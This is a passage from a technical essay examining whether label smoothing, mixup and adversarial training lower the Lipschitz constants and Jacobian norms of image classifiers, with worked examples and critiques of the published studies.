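$$L \ge \frac{\sqrt2\times4.51}{d} \approx \frac{6.4}{d} .$$

MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, prove a similar lower bound in terms of the distance between the targets, and apply it to the probabilities after softmax. The targets of two classes are $\sqrt2\,(1-\varepsilon)$ apart, so for a network that fits its targets exactly, smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.1$ reduces the lower bound on the slope of the probabilities by only 10%, from $1.41/d$ to $1.27/d$. Smoothing affects the logits much more, because without it their lower bound would grow without limit.

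### What the target leaves open

The lower bound is the least slope the network needs, but label smoothing sets no upper bound. The smoothed loss depends on the logits at the training images and contains no derivatives with respect to the image, so two networks can have the same loss and very different Lipschitz constants.

Suppose that each "image" is a single number. Class A fills the interval from 0 to 1 and class B the interval from 2 to 3. Let $z$ be the logit of B minus the logit of A. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the target gap is $\ln 19$, or about 3. Here are three possible functions, all of which change their prediction at 1.5:

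| Function | Slope at the images | Largest slope | Margin at 0 | Certified distance at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $z=6(x-1.5)$ | 6 | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Flat within each class, rising steadily from 1 to 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Flat within each class, rising from 1.495 to 1.505 | 0 | 600 | 3 | 0.005 |

The certified distance is the margin divided by the largest slope. The second and third functions fit the smoothed targets perfectly, so they have the same loss, although one is 100 times as steep as the other. The first function doesn't fit them, because its margins are too large at images far from the boundary. Replacing the first function with the second changes no prediction and leaves the largest slope at 6, but it reduces the certified distance at 0 to a third. The slope at the images drops from 6 to zero, so taking the maximum of Jacobians sampled there would make the change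 look like a great improvement.

Equal margins also limit the certified radii in higher dimensions. If every training image has margin $M^*$ and the closest two images of different classes are $d$ apart, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant gives $L \ge \sqrt2 M^*/d$. The certified radius $M^*/(\sqrt2 L)$ is then at most $d/2$ for every image, including those far from any other class. Without smoothing, those distant images could have larger margins and certified radii.

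### Tighter clusters

Evidence that smoothing does more than rescale comes from Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*. They studied the penultimate layer, whose output $h$ the last layer turns into logits. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$ in the last layer, which they call its template, and its logit is $h^\top w_k$ (leaving out the bias). The squared distance from $h$ to the template is

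$$\|h-w_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2h^\top w_k + \|w_k\|^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same. A larger logit therefore means that the penultimate output is closer to that class's template, and when the wrong classes have equal logits, the output is about equally far from their templates. To see the effect, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected the images' penultimate outputs onto the plane through the three templates.

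They did this for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet, with and without smoothing. Each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing and a much tighter one with it, and the tighter clusters lay at the corners of regular triangles. Accuracy hardly changed. It was 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it on CIFAR-10, 72.1% and 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and 80.9% for both on ImageNet.

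On CIFAR-100 the whole picture was also smaller with smoothing, which a change of scale would explain. But a change of scale can't explain the tighter clusters, because multiplying every output by the same number shrinks the clusters and the distances between them equally. Smoothing therefore changed the shape of the function, in a way that resembles the step from the first row of the table to the second. The network represented images of the same class more similarly, but this is little evidence of how abruptly the outputs change as the input moves from one class to another, so $M/L$ could rise, fall or stay the same.

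Two details suggest that the steep regions still matter. In the CIFAR-100 network, one class formed a very tight cluster in the training set but spread towards the centre of the triangle in the validation set, so new images can fall between the clusters, where the outputs have to change. In ImageNet, the clusters for two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, lay close together without smoothing, with tench, a fish, further away. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc, because each image had to be equally far from the templates of all the wrong classes. The smoothed targets require the same logit gap between the two breeds as between a poodle and a fish. If images of the two breeds are closer together in pixels than images of a poodle and a fish, the network must be steeper between them.

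### Measured Jacobians

MacDonald and colleagues measured how label smoothing affects the Jacobian during training. They trained VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 0.5 and 0.75, five times each. They used gradient descent on the full training set at three learning rates, and trained the networks with smoothing for as many steps as the one without it needed to reach 99% training accuracy. The largest Jacobian norm over 2,500 random images grew less when $\varepsilon$ was larger.

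This Jacobian includes softmax, which could have distorted the comparison, but probably not in favour of smoothing. Softmax multiplies a change in the logits by up to 0.28 at an image where the network's output fits the targets for $\varepsilon=0.5$, compared with about 0.0005 at an image with a margin of 10. High confidence should therefore make the plain network look smoother at most images.

The largest norm, however, probably comes from an image that the network classifies with low confidence. At 99% accuracy, the network puts about 25 of the 2,500 images on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and others are probably close to a boundary, where smaller logits also mean smaller slopes after softmax. The smaller norms are therefore good evidence that the logits became less steep, but smaller logits alone could have reduced the norms. The smoothing was also far stronger than the usual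 0.1.

In a second experiment, closer to normal practice, MacDonald and colleagues trained both networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without batch normalisation, for 90 epochs with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005. Increasing the label smoothing again lowered the Jacobian norm, at least at first. They measured the norm on 1,000 training images, 2% of the training set. If only a few images have very large norms, as Khromov and Singh found for ResNets on CIFAR-10, a sample this small will usually miss most of them.

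Their theory bounds the Lipschitz constant over realistic images by a sum of two terms, maximized over the training images. The first term is the Jacobian norm at the training image, and the second is how much the Jacobian can vary in a ball around that image. In the table's last two rows, the first term is zero and the second accounts for the whole slope. MacDonald and colleagues didn't measure the second term, which they list as a limitation.

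Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, argue that smoothing is a form of Lipschitz regularisation. Apart from a constant factor, the smoothed loss is plain cross-entropy plus a multiple of

$$\Omega = K\ln\sum_{i=1}^K e^{z_i} - \sum_{i=1}^K z_i .$$

This term is lowest when all the logits are equal, for example when the penultimate output $h$ is zero. The paper's first theorem states that $h=0$ minimises $\Omega$. The second applies to a network whose $h$ is zero at every training image and whose gradients can't change too quickly. As the number of images in a bounded region grows, the gaps between them shrink, so the network has to become flat at every image.

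Both theorems concern the smoothing term alone. A network with $h=0$ at every image gives every image the same answer and has no margin. The full loss has its minimum at the gap $M^*$, where $h$ must differ between classes, so the second theorem doesn't apply there. The argument shows which way smoothing pulls the network, but not that the trained network has a better $M/L$.

In their experiment, ResNet34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had smaller penultimate outputs $h$ and smaller Jacobian norms at that layer as $\varepsilon$ increased. Multiplying $h$ by 0.5 would halve both, so this result doesn't show whether the function became smoother or only smaller. The ratio of the two norms would have been more informative. Larger weights in the last layer could also have compensated for a smaller $h$, in which case the logits would have changed less than the penultimate outputs.

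### Smoothed labels and wrong labels

Suppose that, with probability $\varepsilon$, someone replaces an image's label with one drawn at random from all $K$ classes. The expected cross-entropy is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln p(y) - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \ln p(k) ,$$

which is exactly the smoothed loss. If the draw happened afresh every time the network saw the image, training would follow the smoothed loss on average, with noisier gradients. But in a dataset with wrong labels, each image keeps the label it has, and a large enough network can memorise it.

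Memorising wrong labels can raise the Lipschitz constant $L$. If each label is replaced with a uniformly random class with probability $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 9% of the labels are wrong when there are ten classes, because the random draw sometimes returns the correct class. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" may lie much closer to other cats than any real dog does. If the distance to the nearest image with a different label falls from 8 to 4, the lower bound on $L$ doubles for the same margin. Training on the wrong labels with plain cross-entropy also sets no finite target for the margin.

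Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100% of the labels shuffled. At a given width, the sampled Jacobian maximum first rose with the share of shuffled labels and then fell. They attribute the rise to memorisation and the fall to networks that can no longer fit all the wrong labels. If the labels are 1 or −1 at random and the network can't memorise any of them, its best prediction is 0 everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The result is the same for the smoothed loss at $\varepsilon=1$, where $M^*=\ln 1=0$. Very wide networks fitted random labels with a smaller sampled maximum than narrower ones, so the rise depends on capacity too.

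Luo and colleagues trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units on MNIST and found that the spectral-norm product decreased steadily as the share of random labels rose from 0 to 1. Their model of the layer norms predicts this decrease because random labels multiply the accumulated drift by $1-\varepsilon$ and the accumulated effect of gradient noise by $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the product would therefore stay at its initial value.

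The prediction assumes that the random labels contribute no average gradient. However, their average gradient with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p(k)-1/K$, which is zero only when all classes have equal probability. With ten classes, it is 0.81 for a correct class with a probability of 0.91. The same gradient term gives label smoothing its finite target. The assumption also fails once a network starts to memorise, because the gradient then depends on the particular wrong label of each image.

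The two studies' use of different measures is a weak explanation for a network with only three layers of weights. The product can fall while the sampled maximum rises, but in Khromov and Singh's small fully connected network, the two grew by almost the same factor during training. Too little capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because the MNIST network has about 535,000 weights for 60,000 training images and could probably memorise many wrong labels.

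Training length seems the most likely explanation. Ko and colleagues cite earlier work in which stopping training early kept networks from memorising wrong labels. Before memorisation, the effects of wrong labels on similar images largely average out, so the network behaves as if its labels were smooth. Luo and colleagues used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, but their description of the experiment doesn't give the training length. If their networks had not yet memorised the wrong labels, the product would fall as label noise increased, as they observed. Continuing the runs until the networks fit every label would test this explanation. If it is correct, the product for moderately noisy labels would eventually overtake the product for clean ones.

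## What does mixup change between training points?

Mixup makes a network's output change more gradually along the straight lines between training images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found smaller input gradients along these lines in a network trained with mixup on CIFAR-10. But mixup puts little or no limit on the slope in directions in which the training images hardly differ. At the images themselves, it can make a network flatter or steeper.

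### Two images

If two training images at distance $d$ have labels 0 and 1, a network with a single output must change by 1 over that distance to fit both, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $1/d$. A straight line from 0 to 1 has exactly this slope. Another function stays at 0 for almost half the distance, rises linearly to 1 within $d/100$ and then stays at 1. Its constant is $100/d$, but both functions have zero loss under ordinary training with squared error.

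Mixup assigns a target of $t$ to the blend a fraction $t$ of the way from the first image to the second. The straight line matches these targets exactly, while the step has a mean squared error of about 0.08 when all values of $t$ are equally likely. Replacing the step with the line cuts the largest slope from $100/d$ to $1/d$ but raises the slope at the two images from zero to $1/d$.

The function's local Lipschitz constant on the line equals $1/d$ only if the function is flat in every direction perpendicular to the line. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are 3,071 such directions. Adding a function that is zero along the line but very steep away from it leaves the mixup loss on the line unchanged.

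With cross-entropy, it is the probability that should follow a straight line, and the logits then follow a curve. A probability of $t$ requires a difference of $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ between the two logits. The slope of this difference along the line is

$$\frac{1}{d\,t(1-t)} ,$$

which is $4/d$ at the midpoint and about $11/d$ at $t=0.1$, and grows without limit towards either image. A network that fitted every blend exactly would therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant for its logits, and it would be steepest right next to the training images. Real networks stop short of an exact fit, but the example shows that mixup's straight line doesn't guarantee a small constant on the logits.

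### When blends disagree

With more than two training images, a blend of one pair can coincide with another image, or with a blend of another pair, that has a different label. Suppose three "images" are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1 and 0. Blending the first and third equally gives the number 1 with label 0, but the real image there has label 1. *MetaMixUp* (Mai, Hu and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of collision "manifold intrusion", a term from earlier work.

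With squared error, the best output at any point is the average label there. Between 0 and 1, blends of the first two images are twice as dense as blends of the outer two, because the outer two are twice as far apart. The average label at $x$ is therefore $\tfrac23x$, which approaches 2/3 near the middle image. But mixup sometimes pairs an image with itself, so the middle image also appears unblended, with label 1, and the ideal function jumps from 2/3 to 1 at that single point. A continuous network that fits the jump becomes extremely steep. If it does not fit the jump, its slope can fall from 1 to 2/3, but its output at the middle image is then too low.

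*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives a general formula for the best possible classifier under mixup. This classifier also minimises the ordinary training loss under mild conditions on the data, but the paper gives an example in which it doesn't.

Exact collisions should be rare among photographs, but near-collisions also matter. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) computes a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any function that fits CIFAR-10. The limit is 0.073 for the training images alone and 0.11 with all their mixup blends, about 50% higher. Mixing only images that lie close together gives values in between. These limits are computed from the dataset, and a trained network can stay below 0.11 by averaging conflicting labels instead of fitting them all. Still, the higher limit shows that mixup does not necessarily lower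 the constant, even though a straight line is the least steep way to connect two points.

### The expansion around each image

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, rewrite the mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus penalties on the network's derivatives. They start from losses of the form $h(f(x)) - y f(x)$. For two-class cross-entropy, $f$ is the difference between the logits and $h(f)=\ln(1+e^f)$.

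Such a loss is linear in the label, so a blended label gives the same loss on average as a whole label drawn at random, $y_i$ with probability $t$ and $y_j$ otherwise. Regrouping the terms shows that mixup is exactly equivalent to keeping the label of image $x_i$ and moving the image a random fraction $s$ of the way towards another training image $r$. With $\alpha=1$, the average of $s$ is 1/3 and the average of $s^2$ is 1/6.

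The approximation comes next. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss at $x_i+s(r-x_i)$ to second order in $s$, assuming that $h$ and $f$ are twice differentiable. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of class 1 at $x_i$, and $\bar x$ the mean training image. The first added term is

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar x-x_i) .$$

$R_1$ depends only on how the output changes as the input moves from $x_i$ towards the mean image. It raises the loss if the network grows less sure of the correct class in that direction and lowers the loss if the network grows more sure. It does not penalize the size of the gradient.

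The second term is such a penalty, weighted by direction:

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\Big[C+(\bar x-x_i)(\bar x-x_i)^\top\Big]\nabla f(x_i) .$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training images. Suppose the images have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. The part of the penalty that contains $C$ is then 10,000 times as large for a slope in the first direction as for an equal slope in the second. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so most of the variance lies in broad, smooth patterns. The penalty is therefore weak for fine patterns, and a network can stay steep in those directions.

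The last term contains the second derivatives of the network:

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\big] .$$

It can be positive or negative. In a ReLU network it is zero away from the kinks.

Some of this regularisation only shrinks the logits. Suppose the mean image is zero and the ReLU network has no biases, so $\nabla f(x_i)^\top x_i=f(x_i)$. For an image of class 1, $R_1$ then contributes $(1-p_i)f(x_i)$ times a constant, and the second part of $R_2$ contributes $p_i(1-p_i)f(x_i)^2$ times another constant. Both depend on the gradient only through the logit. Only the part with $C$ also penalises slopes that leave the logit at $x_i$ unchanged.

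Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the angle between the gradient and the image to convert the directional penalty into a penalty on the whole gradient, as a step towards a result about adversarial loss. The result is weaker when the cosine of this angle is smaller. In a test with 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several points had cosines above 0.8. At a cosine of 0.06, the squared slope along the image is only about 0.4% of the squared gradient norm.

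The expansion also fails to penalise the steep step between two images, because the step is flat at both of them and $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are all zero. The true mixup loss penalises it heavily. The expansion is accurate when $s$ is small, but with $\alpha=1$ the image moves a third of the way to another image on average and may cross many kinks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate loss stayed close to the real one for logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on two interleaved crescents of points in a plane. This is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate for a deep convolutional network.

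### Shrinking images and labels

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, expand the loss around different points, which separates out a label-smoothing effect. They arrange each pair so that the first image always has the larger weight, between 1/2 and 1, and call the average of this weight $\bar\theta$. Mixup is then the same as training on

$$\tilde x_i = \bar x+\bar\theta(x_i-\bar x), \qquad \tilde y_i = \bar y+\bar\theta(y_i-\bar y),$$

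with random disturbances of mean zero added to both. With $\alpha=1$, $\bar\theta$ is 3/4, so every image and every label moves a quarter of the way to its mean. For ten equally common classes, the correct class has a target of 0.775 and each of the others 0.025. These are the targets of label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.25$, and they set a finite logit gap of $\ln 31$, or 3.43.

This gap is smaller than the 4.51 for label smoothing with the usual $\varepsilon=0.1$, but mixup also moves the images closer together. For two images originally at distance $d$, the gap requires a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt2\times3.43/(0.75d)$, about $6.5/d$, compared with $6.4/d$ for label smoothing. If the network outputs its predictions directly, as with squared error, the two shrinkages cancel exactly and the required slope doesn't change. In a related result, Carratino and colleagues prove that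 for a linear model with squared error, the best solution is the same with or without mixup.

The disturbances add a penalty that pulls the Jacobian towards a target set by the data, whereas dropout's penalty pulls it towards zero. With squared error, the target at each shrunken image is the Jacobian of a least-squares linear model fitted to the data, with extra weight on that image. In the two-image example, the linear model has slope $1/d$, so the penalty flattens a network that is steeper than this at the images and steepens one that is flatter. With cross-entropy and two classes, the target is the linear model's slope divided by $p(1-p)$. At even odds this is $4/d$, which matches the exact calculation.

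Carratino and colleagues describe this effect as a reduction of the Lipschitz constant. That holds only where the linear model is less steep than the network would otherwise be. A least-squares model can be very steep in directions in which the images vary little, because it can use a weak feature only by giving it a large weight.

Like dropout's penalty, the cross-entropy penalty almost vanishes where the network is nearly certain. Mixup partly prevents this by softening the targets, so the penalty still has an effect at images that are easy to classify. At a correct-class probability of 0.775, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.17, compared with about 0.0004 at a margin of 10 with ten classes.

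To test their approximation, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss. They left out the term with second derivatives because it made training unstable. The loss and accuracy curves resembled those of real mixup. This is better support for the approximation than the two-dimensional test, although similar accuracy doesn't imply similar gradients. The researchers also evaluated the penalty terms on trained models and found them smallest for models trained with mixup. This suggests that the Jacobians at the shrunken images were closer to the linear model's, but their norms may not have been smaller.

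Because mixup trains the network on shrunken images, Carratino and colleagues recommend shrinking test images in the same way and dividing the outputs by $\bar\theta$. The corrected network's Jacobian at an image equals the original network's Jacobian at the shrunken image. The correction therefore doesn't change the Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but it could change the largest Jacobian norm found on a sample of images.

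### The Lipschitz constant of the gradient

A different claim concerns how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. Suppose that $f$ has a single output and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant $\kappa$. Gyawali, Ghimire and Wang (2020), in *Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization*, start from the inequality

$$f(tx_1+(1-t)x_2)-\big[t f(x_1)+(1-t)f(x_2)\big] \le \frac{t(1-t)\,\kappa}{2}\,\|x_1-x_2\|^2 .$$

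The left side measures how far $f$ departs from a straight line between two images. The paper argues that $\kappa$ is the only term on the right that can change during training, so minimising the mixup loss controls $\kappa$.

A smaller departure from the line lowers the minimum $\kappa$ that the inequality requires, but $\kappa$ itself can stay as large as before. For example, a function could be a straight line between two images at distance 8, plus a ripple $0.001\sin(1000x)$. It never departs from the line between its end values by more than 0.002, so at the midpoint the inequality guarantees only that $\kappa$ is at least 0.00025. The true value is 1,000, and the ripple changes the slope by up to 1 in either direction.

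Gyawali and colleagues' proof also assumes that $f$ is convex, which a neural network usually isn't. Mai and colleagues had proved the inequality a year earlier without this assumption, and they state the implication in the right direction: controlling $\kappa$ requires a small mixup loss. Their proof still requires a continuous gradient. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at the kinks, so $\kappa$ is normally infinite and the inequality gives no information. The claim has nevertheless spread to applied work, including *Mixup Domain Adaptations for Dynamic Remaining Useful Life Predictions* (2024), which cites it as a reason to choose the mixing weights carefully.

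Even reducing $\kappa$ to zero would not limit the Lipschitz constant of $f$. The function $f(x)=1000x$ has a constant gradient, so $\kappa=0$, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Gyawali and colleagues acknowledge that mixup doesn't limit the slope, and they penalise the slope separately. Near each training image, they search for the change in input that moves the output most relative to the size of the change, and penalise that ratio. Combining this penalty with mixup improved their results when few images had labels.

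Mixup influences the slope along a line between two training images, because the labels at both ends fix the total change, but it leaves the slope in other directions free. Related methods have the same limit. *Fair Mixup* (2021), which uses interpolation to reduce differences in how a model treats two groups, penalises the product of the Jacobian with the difference $x_0-x_1$ between two inputs, and contrasts this with penalising the Jacobian's norm. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, studied networks that learn how physical systems change over time. Training such a network on points interpolated along a trajectory constrained its Jacobian in the direction of motion but left the norm free. Their networks aren't classifiers and their targets aren't blended labels, so the result is only an analogy for mixup.

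### Gradients at and between images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured this directly by comparing two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training procedure, one with mixup and one without. At blends of two randomly chosen training images, the average norm of the input gradient was smaller with mixup. They plot this result but give no values in the text, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. At the same blends, the mixup network also less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image.

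The caption doesn't specify whether the gradients "of the model" are those of the logits, the probabilities or the loss. If they are gradients of the logits, smaller logits alone could explain the result, and the plot doesn't include the margins needed to check. An average over random blends also gives little information about the steepest point. The plot is good evidence that the typical slope between images fell in this network, but weak evidence about the network's Lipschitz constant.

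None of these studies directly compares Jacobian norms at the training images with and without mixup, and the theory allows mixup to raise or lower them. The five-method experiment of Luo and colleagues tracked only a product of layer norms, which can't distinguish slopes at images from slopes between them. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) still lists smoother gradients between samples as something to look for in complex models, and proposes plotting the logits against the mixing weight on real datasets. It predicts a roughly straight line, but for a perfect fit with cross-entropy, the two-image calculation gives one only near the middle, and the logits bend sharply near the images.

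Memorising wrong labels can raise a network's Lipschitz constant, so experiments with wrong labels give indirect evidence of how mixup affects the network around individual images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs. Without mixup, the network reproduced all but 0.28% of the corrupted labels. With mixup at $\alpha=8$, it failed to reproduce 86.3% of them, and its final test error was 6.4% instead of 16.6%. With dropout at a rate of 0.7, it failed to reproduce 83.6%, but it fitted the correct labels less well. A network that doesn't memorise wrong labels has less need for steep changes around single images, so mixup probably lowers the constant when many labels are wrong. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, because the usual CIFAR-10 labels contain far fewer errors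 and $\alpha=8$ is much stronger than the usual setting of 1.

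## Which Lipschitz constant does adversarial training lower?

Adversarial training lowers the local Lipschitz constant around images, in the norm that limits the attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured an average local constant on CIFAR-10 16 times smaller with adversarial training than without it. The constant can increase in other norms or far from the images, because the training objective doesn't restrain it there.

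### A penalty on the input gradient

Mixup moves an image towards another training image, whereas adversarial training moves it in whatever direction raises the loss most. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g^\top\delta$. If the attack has an L2 limit of $r$, its best choice is a step of length $r$ along $g$, which raises the loss by $r\|g\|_2$. With an L∞ limit, the best choice is the FGSM step, $r\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which raises the loss by $r\|g\|_1$. For any norm,

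$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + r\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest value of $g^\top\delta$ over all changes $\delta$ of length 1. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the slope of the loss, with distances between images measured in the attack's norm.

The choice of attack affects which gradients the penalty favours. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size, its L1 norm is about 55 times its L2 norm. If only one entry is nonzero, the two norms are equal. Training against L∞ attacks penalises the L1 norm, so it favours gradients concentrated on few pixels.

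### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the effect of the attack on the margin is exact. Let the labels be $y=\pm1$ and the output $w^\top x+b$. The worst L∞ change is $-r\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it reduces the margin $m=y(w^\top x+b)$ to

$$m - r\|w\|_1 .$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant for L∞ changes to the image. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, set this beside a weight decay that penalises the same norm:

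$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-r\|w\|_1)}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

Adversarial training puts the norm inside the logarithm, while weight decay adds it outside. Without a bias term, doubling the weights doubles both $m$ and $r\|w\|_1$. If every training image keeps a positive margin under attack, scaling up the weights therefore always lowers the adversarial loss, and the Lipschitz constant can grow without limit. Weight decay stops this growth because the penalty eventually outweighs the remaining reduction in the loss.

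Suppose there are only two images, one from each class. The first has one strong feature with the value 1 and 100 weak features with the value 0.1, and the second has the same values with opposite signs. Ordinary gradient descent from zero weights gives each feature a weight proportional to its value in the first image. An L∞ attack with $r=0.25$ can change a weak feature from 0.1 to −0.15, so any weight on it reduces the margin under attack. The best weights for the weak features under adversarial training are therefore zero.

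| Training | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Margin | L∞ distance to boundary | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table scales both classifiers so that the strong weight is 1, which doesn't affect the distances. Adversarial training makes the boundary 5.5 times as far away in L∞ but brings it closer in L2 and L1. It also keeps increasing the strong weight, so the Lipschitz constant rises in every norm while robustness to L∞ attacks improves. The L1 weight decay with $\lambda=0.1$ would also give the weak features zero weight, but the strong weight would stop growing at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

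Galloway and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a linear classifier that separates the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. In an earlier experiment with ordinary training, the error was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% under FGSM with $r=0.25$. With L2 weight decay and suitable starting weights, Galloway and colleagues got 4% and 59%. FGSM training gave about 4% and 29%, but setting about 20 pixels to full brightness was enough to reduce that classifier's accuracy to chance. The classifier trained with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. This fits the formula, because a classifier that relies on few pixels is vulnerable to large changes in those pixels.

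However, Galloway and colleagues designed the pixel attack against models trained with FGSM or strong L1 decay, choosing the pixels from those models' largest and smallest weights, so it was not a neutral test. They still conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, partly because adversarial training can fail when $r$ is large. At $r=0.5$, their classifier didn't learn. In the example above, the same happens once $r$ exceeds 1, because the attack can then reverse even the strong feature, so the best weights are all zero.

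Weight decay can also complement adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues trained a small convolutional network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, using label smoothing and, after 50 epochs, PGD adversarial training. Adding L2 weight decay usually raised the network's accuracy under PGD attack by 3 to 6 percentage points for L∞ radii below 16/255. They didn't measure Lipschitz constants, so the result doesn't show whether weight decay made the network smoother or helped in some other way.

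### Small gradients without small slopes

The first-order penalty concerns the loss, but the Lipschitz constant concerns the logits. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x\ell = J(x)^\top(p-q) ,$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $q$ the target. The gradient shrinks if the Jacobian shrinks, but also if the network becomes more confident and $p$ approaches $q$.

Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their logits is exactly linear in the image, with an L2 slope of 10. For an image with a margin of 5, the gradient of the loss has norm 0.067. Doubling all the logits doubles the slope to 20 but reduces the gradient norm to 0.0009. A penalty on the gradient alone would therefore be smaller after the Lipschitz constant doubled.

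Scaling up the logits raises the actual worst-case loss when the attack can change the predicted class. With an L2 radius of 0.6, the attack lowers the margin from 5 to −1, which gives a loss of 1.31, while the first-order formula gives only 0.047. Doubling the logits raises the actual loss to 2.13 but lowers the formula's value to 0.0006. The formula fails even though the logits are linear, because cross-entropy is strongly curved. Real adversarial training therefore discourages large logits on images whose predicted class the attack can change, but still favours them on other images.

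The gradient also reflects only one combination of the logits, the one with weights $p-q$, and the Jacobian may amplify changes to the image much more along another.

### From the gradient to the Jacobian norm

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a closer link to the Jacobian for a modified adversarial loss. Let $a$ be the norm that limits the attack and $b$ a norm on the logits. The operator norm

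$$\|J(x)\|_{a,b} = \max_{\|v\|_a=1}\|J(x)\,v\|_b$$

is the most that the Jacobian can magnify a change, and it equals the spectral norm when both norms are L2. The theorem covers ReLU networks and the norms L1, L2 and L∞. It replaces the cross-entropy at the altered image with the distance that the logits move, and requires a radius so small that no ReLU in the network switches on or off within the ball. The objective then becomes

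$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_a\le r}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_b\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda r\,\|J(x)\|_{a,b}\Big] .$$

This equality is simple because the network is linear throughout the ball. The main result is that, in the limit of infinitely large steps, PGD performs the same calculation as a version of the power method applied to the whole network's Jacobian rather than a single convolution. For some pairs of norms, such as L∞ on images and L2 on logits, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum.

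The experiments cover standard adversarial training, but the theorem does not, because the cross-entropy gradient fixes the direction in logit space to $p-q$. Roth and colleagues trained versions of a 7-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, one of them with PGD attacks at an L2 radius of 1.75. They computed the Jacobian's singular values at 200 test images, both clean and attacked. Adversarial training reduced the singular values considerably, as did directly penalising the Jacobian's spectral norm at the training images. The two networks were about equally robust.

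In the adversarially trained network, the largest singular value stayed low up to about the training radius around the images, but it grew large in the ordinary network. However, Roth and colleagues plot the singular values for the penultimate layer, not the logits, so larger weights in the last layer could have offset part of the reduction.

They also tried Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the spectral norm of each layer, which hardly changed the local singular values. They chose the strength of each penalty so that accuracy on unaltered images would be close to adversarial training's 83.6%, and the layer penalty gave 81.5%. A method can therefore lower the layer norms and reduce accuracy without making the network much smoother around images. Batch normalisation may explain part of this, because it cancels the scale of the kernels that the penalty shrinks.

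### Local constants in trained networks

Yang and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each test image for the point at which the output had changed most relative to the distance moved. Their measure is the average over $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le r}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x_i-x'\|_\infty} ,$$

which they estimated with ten PGD-like steps. Such a search can miss steeper points, so it tends to underestimate each local constant. The average also says little about the worst image. It does, however, look around the images and not only at them.

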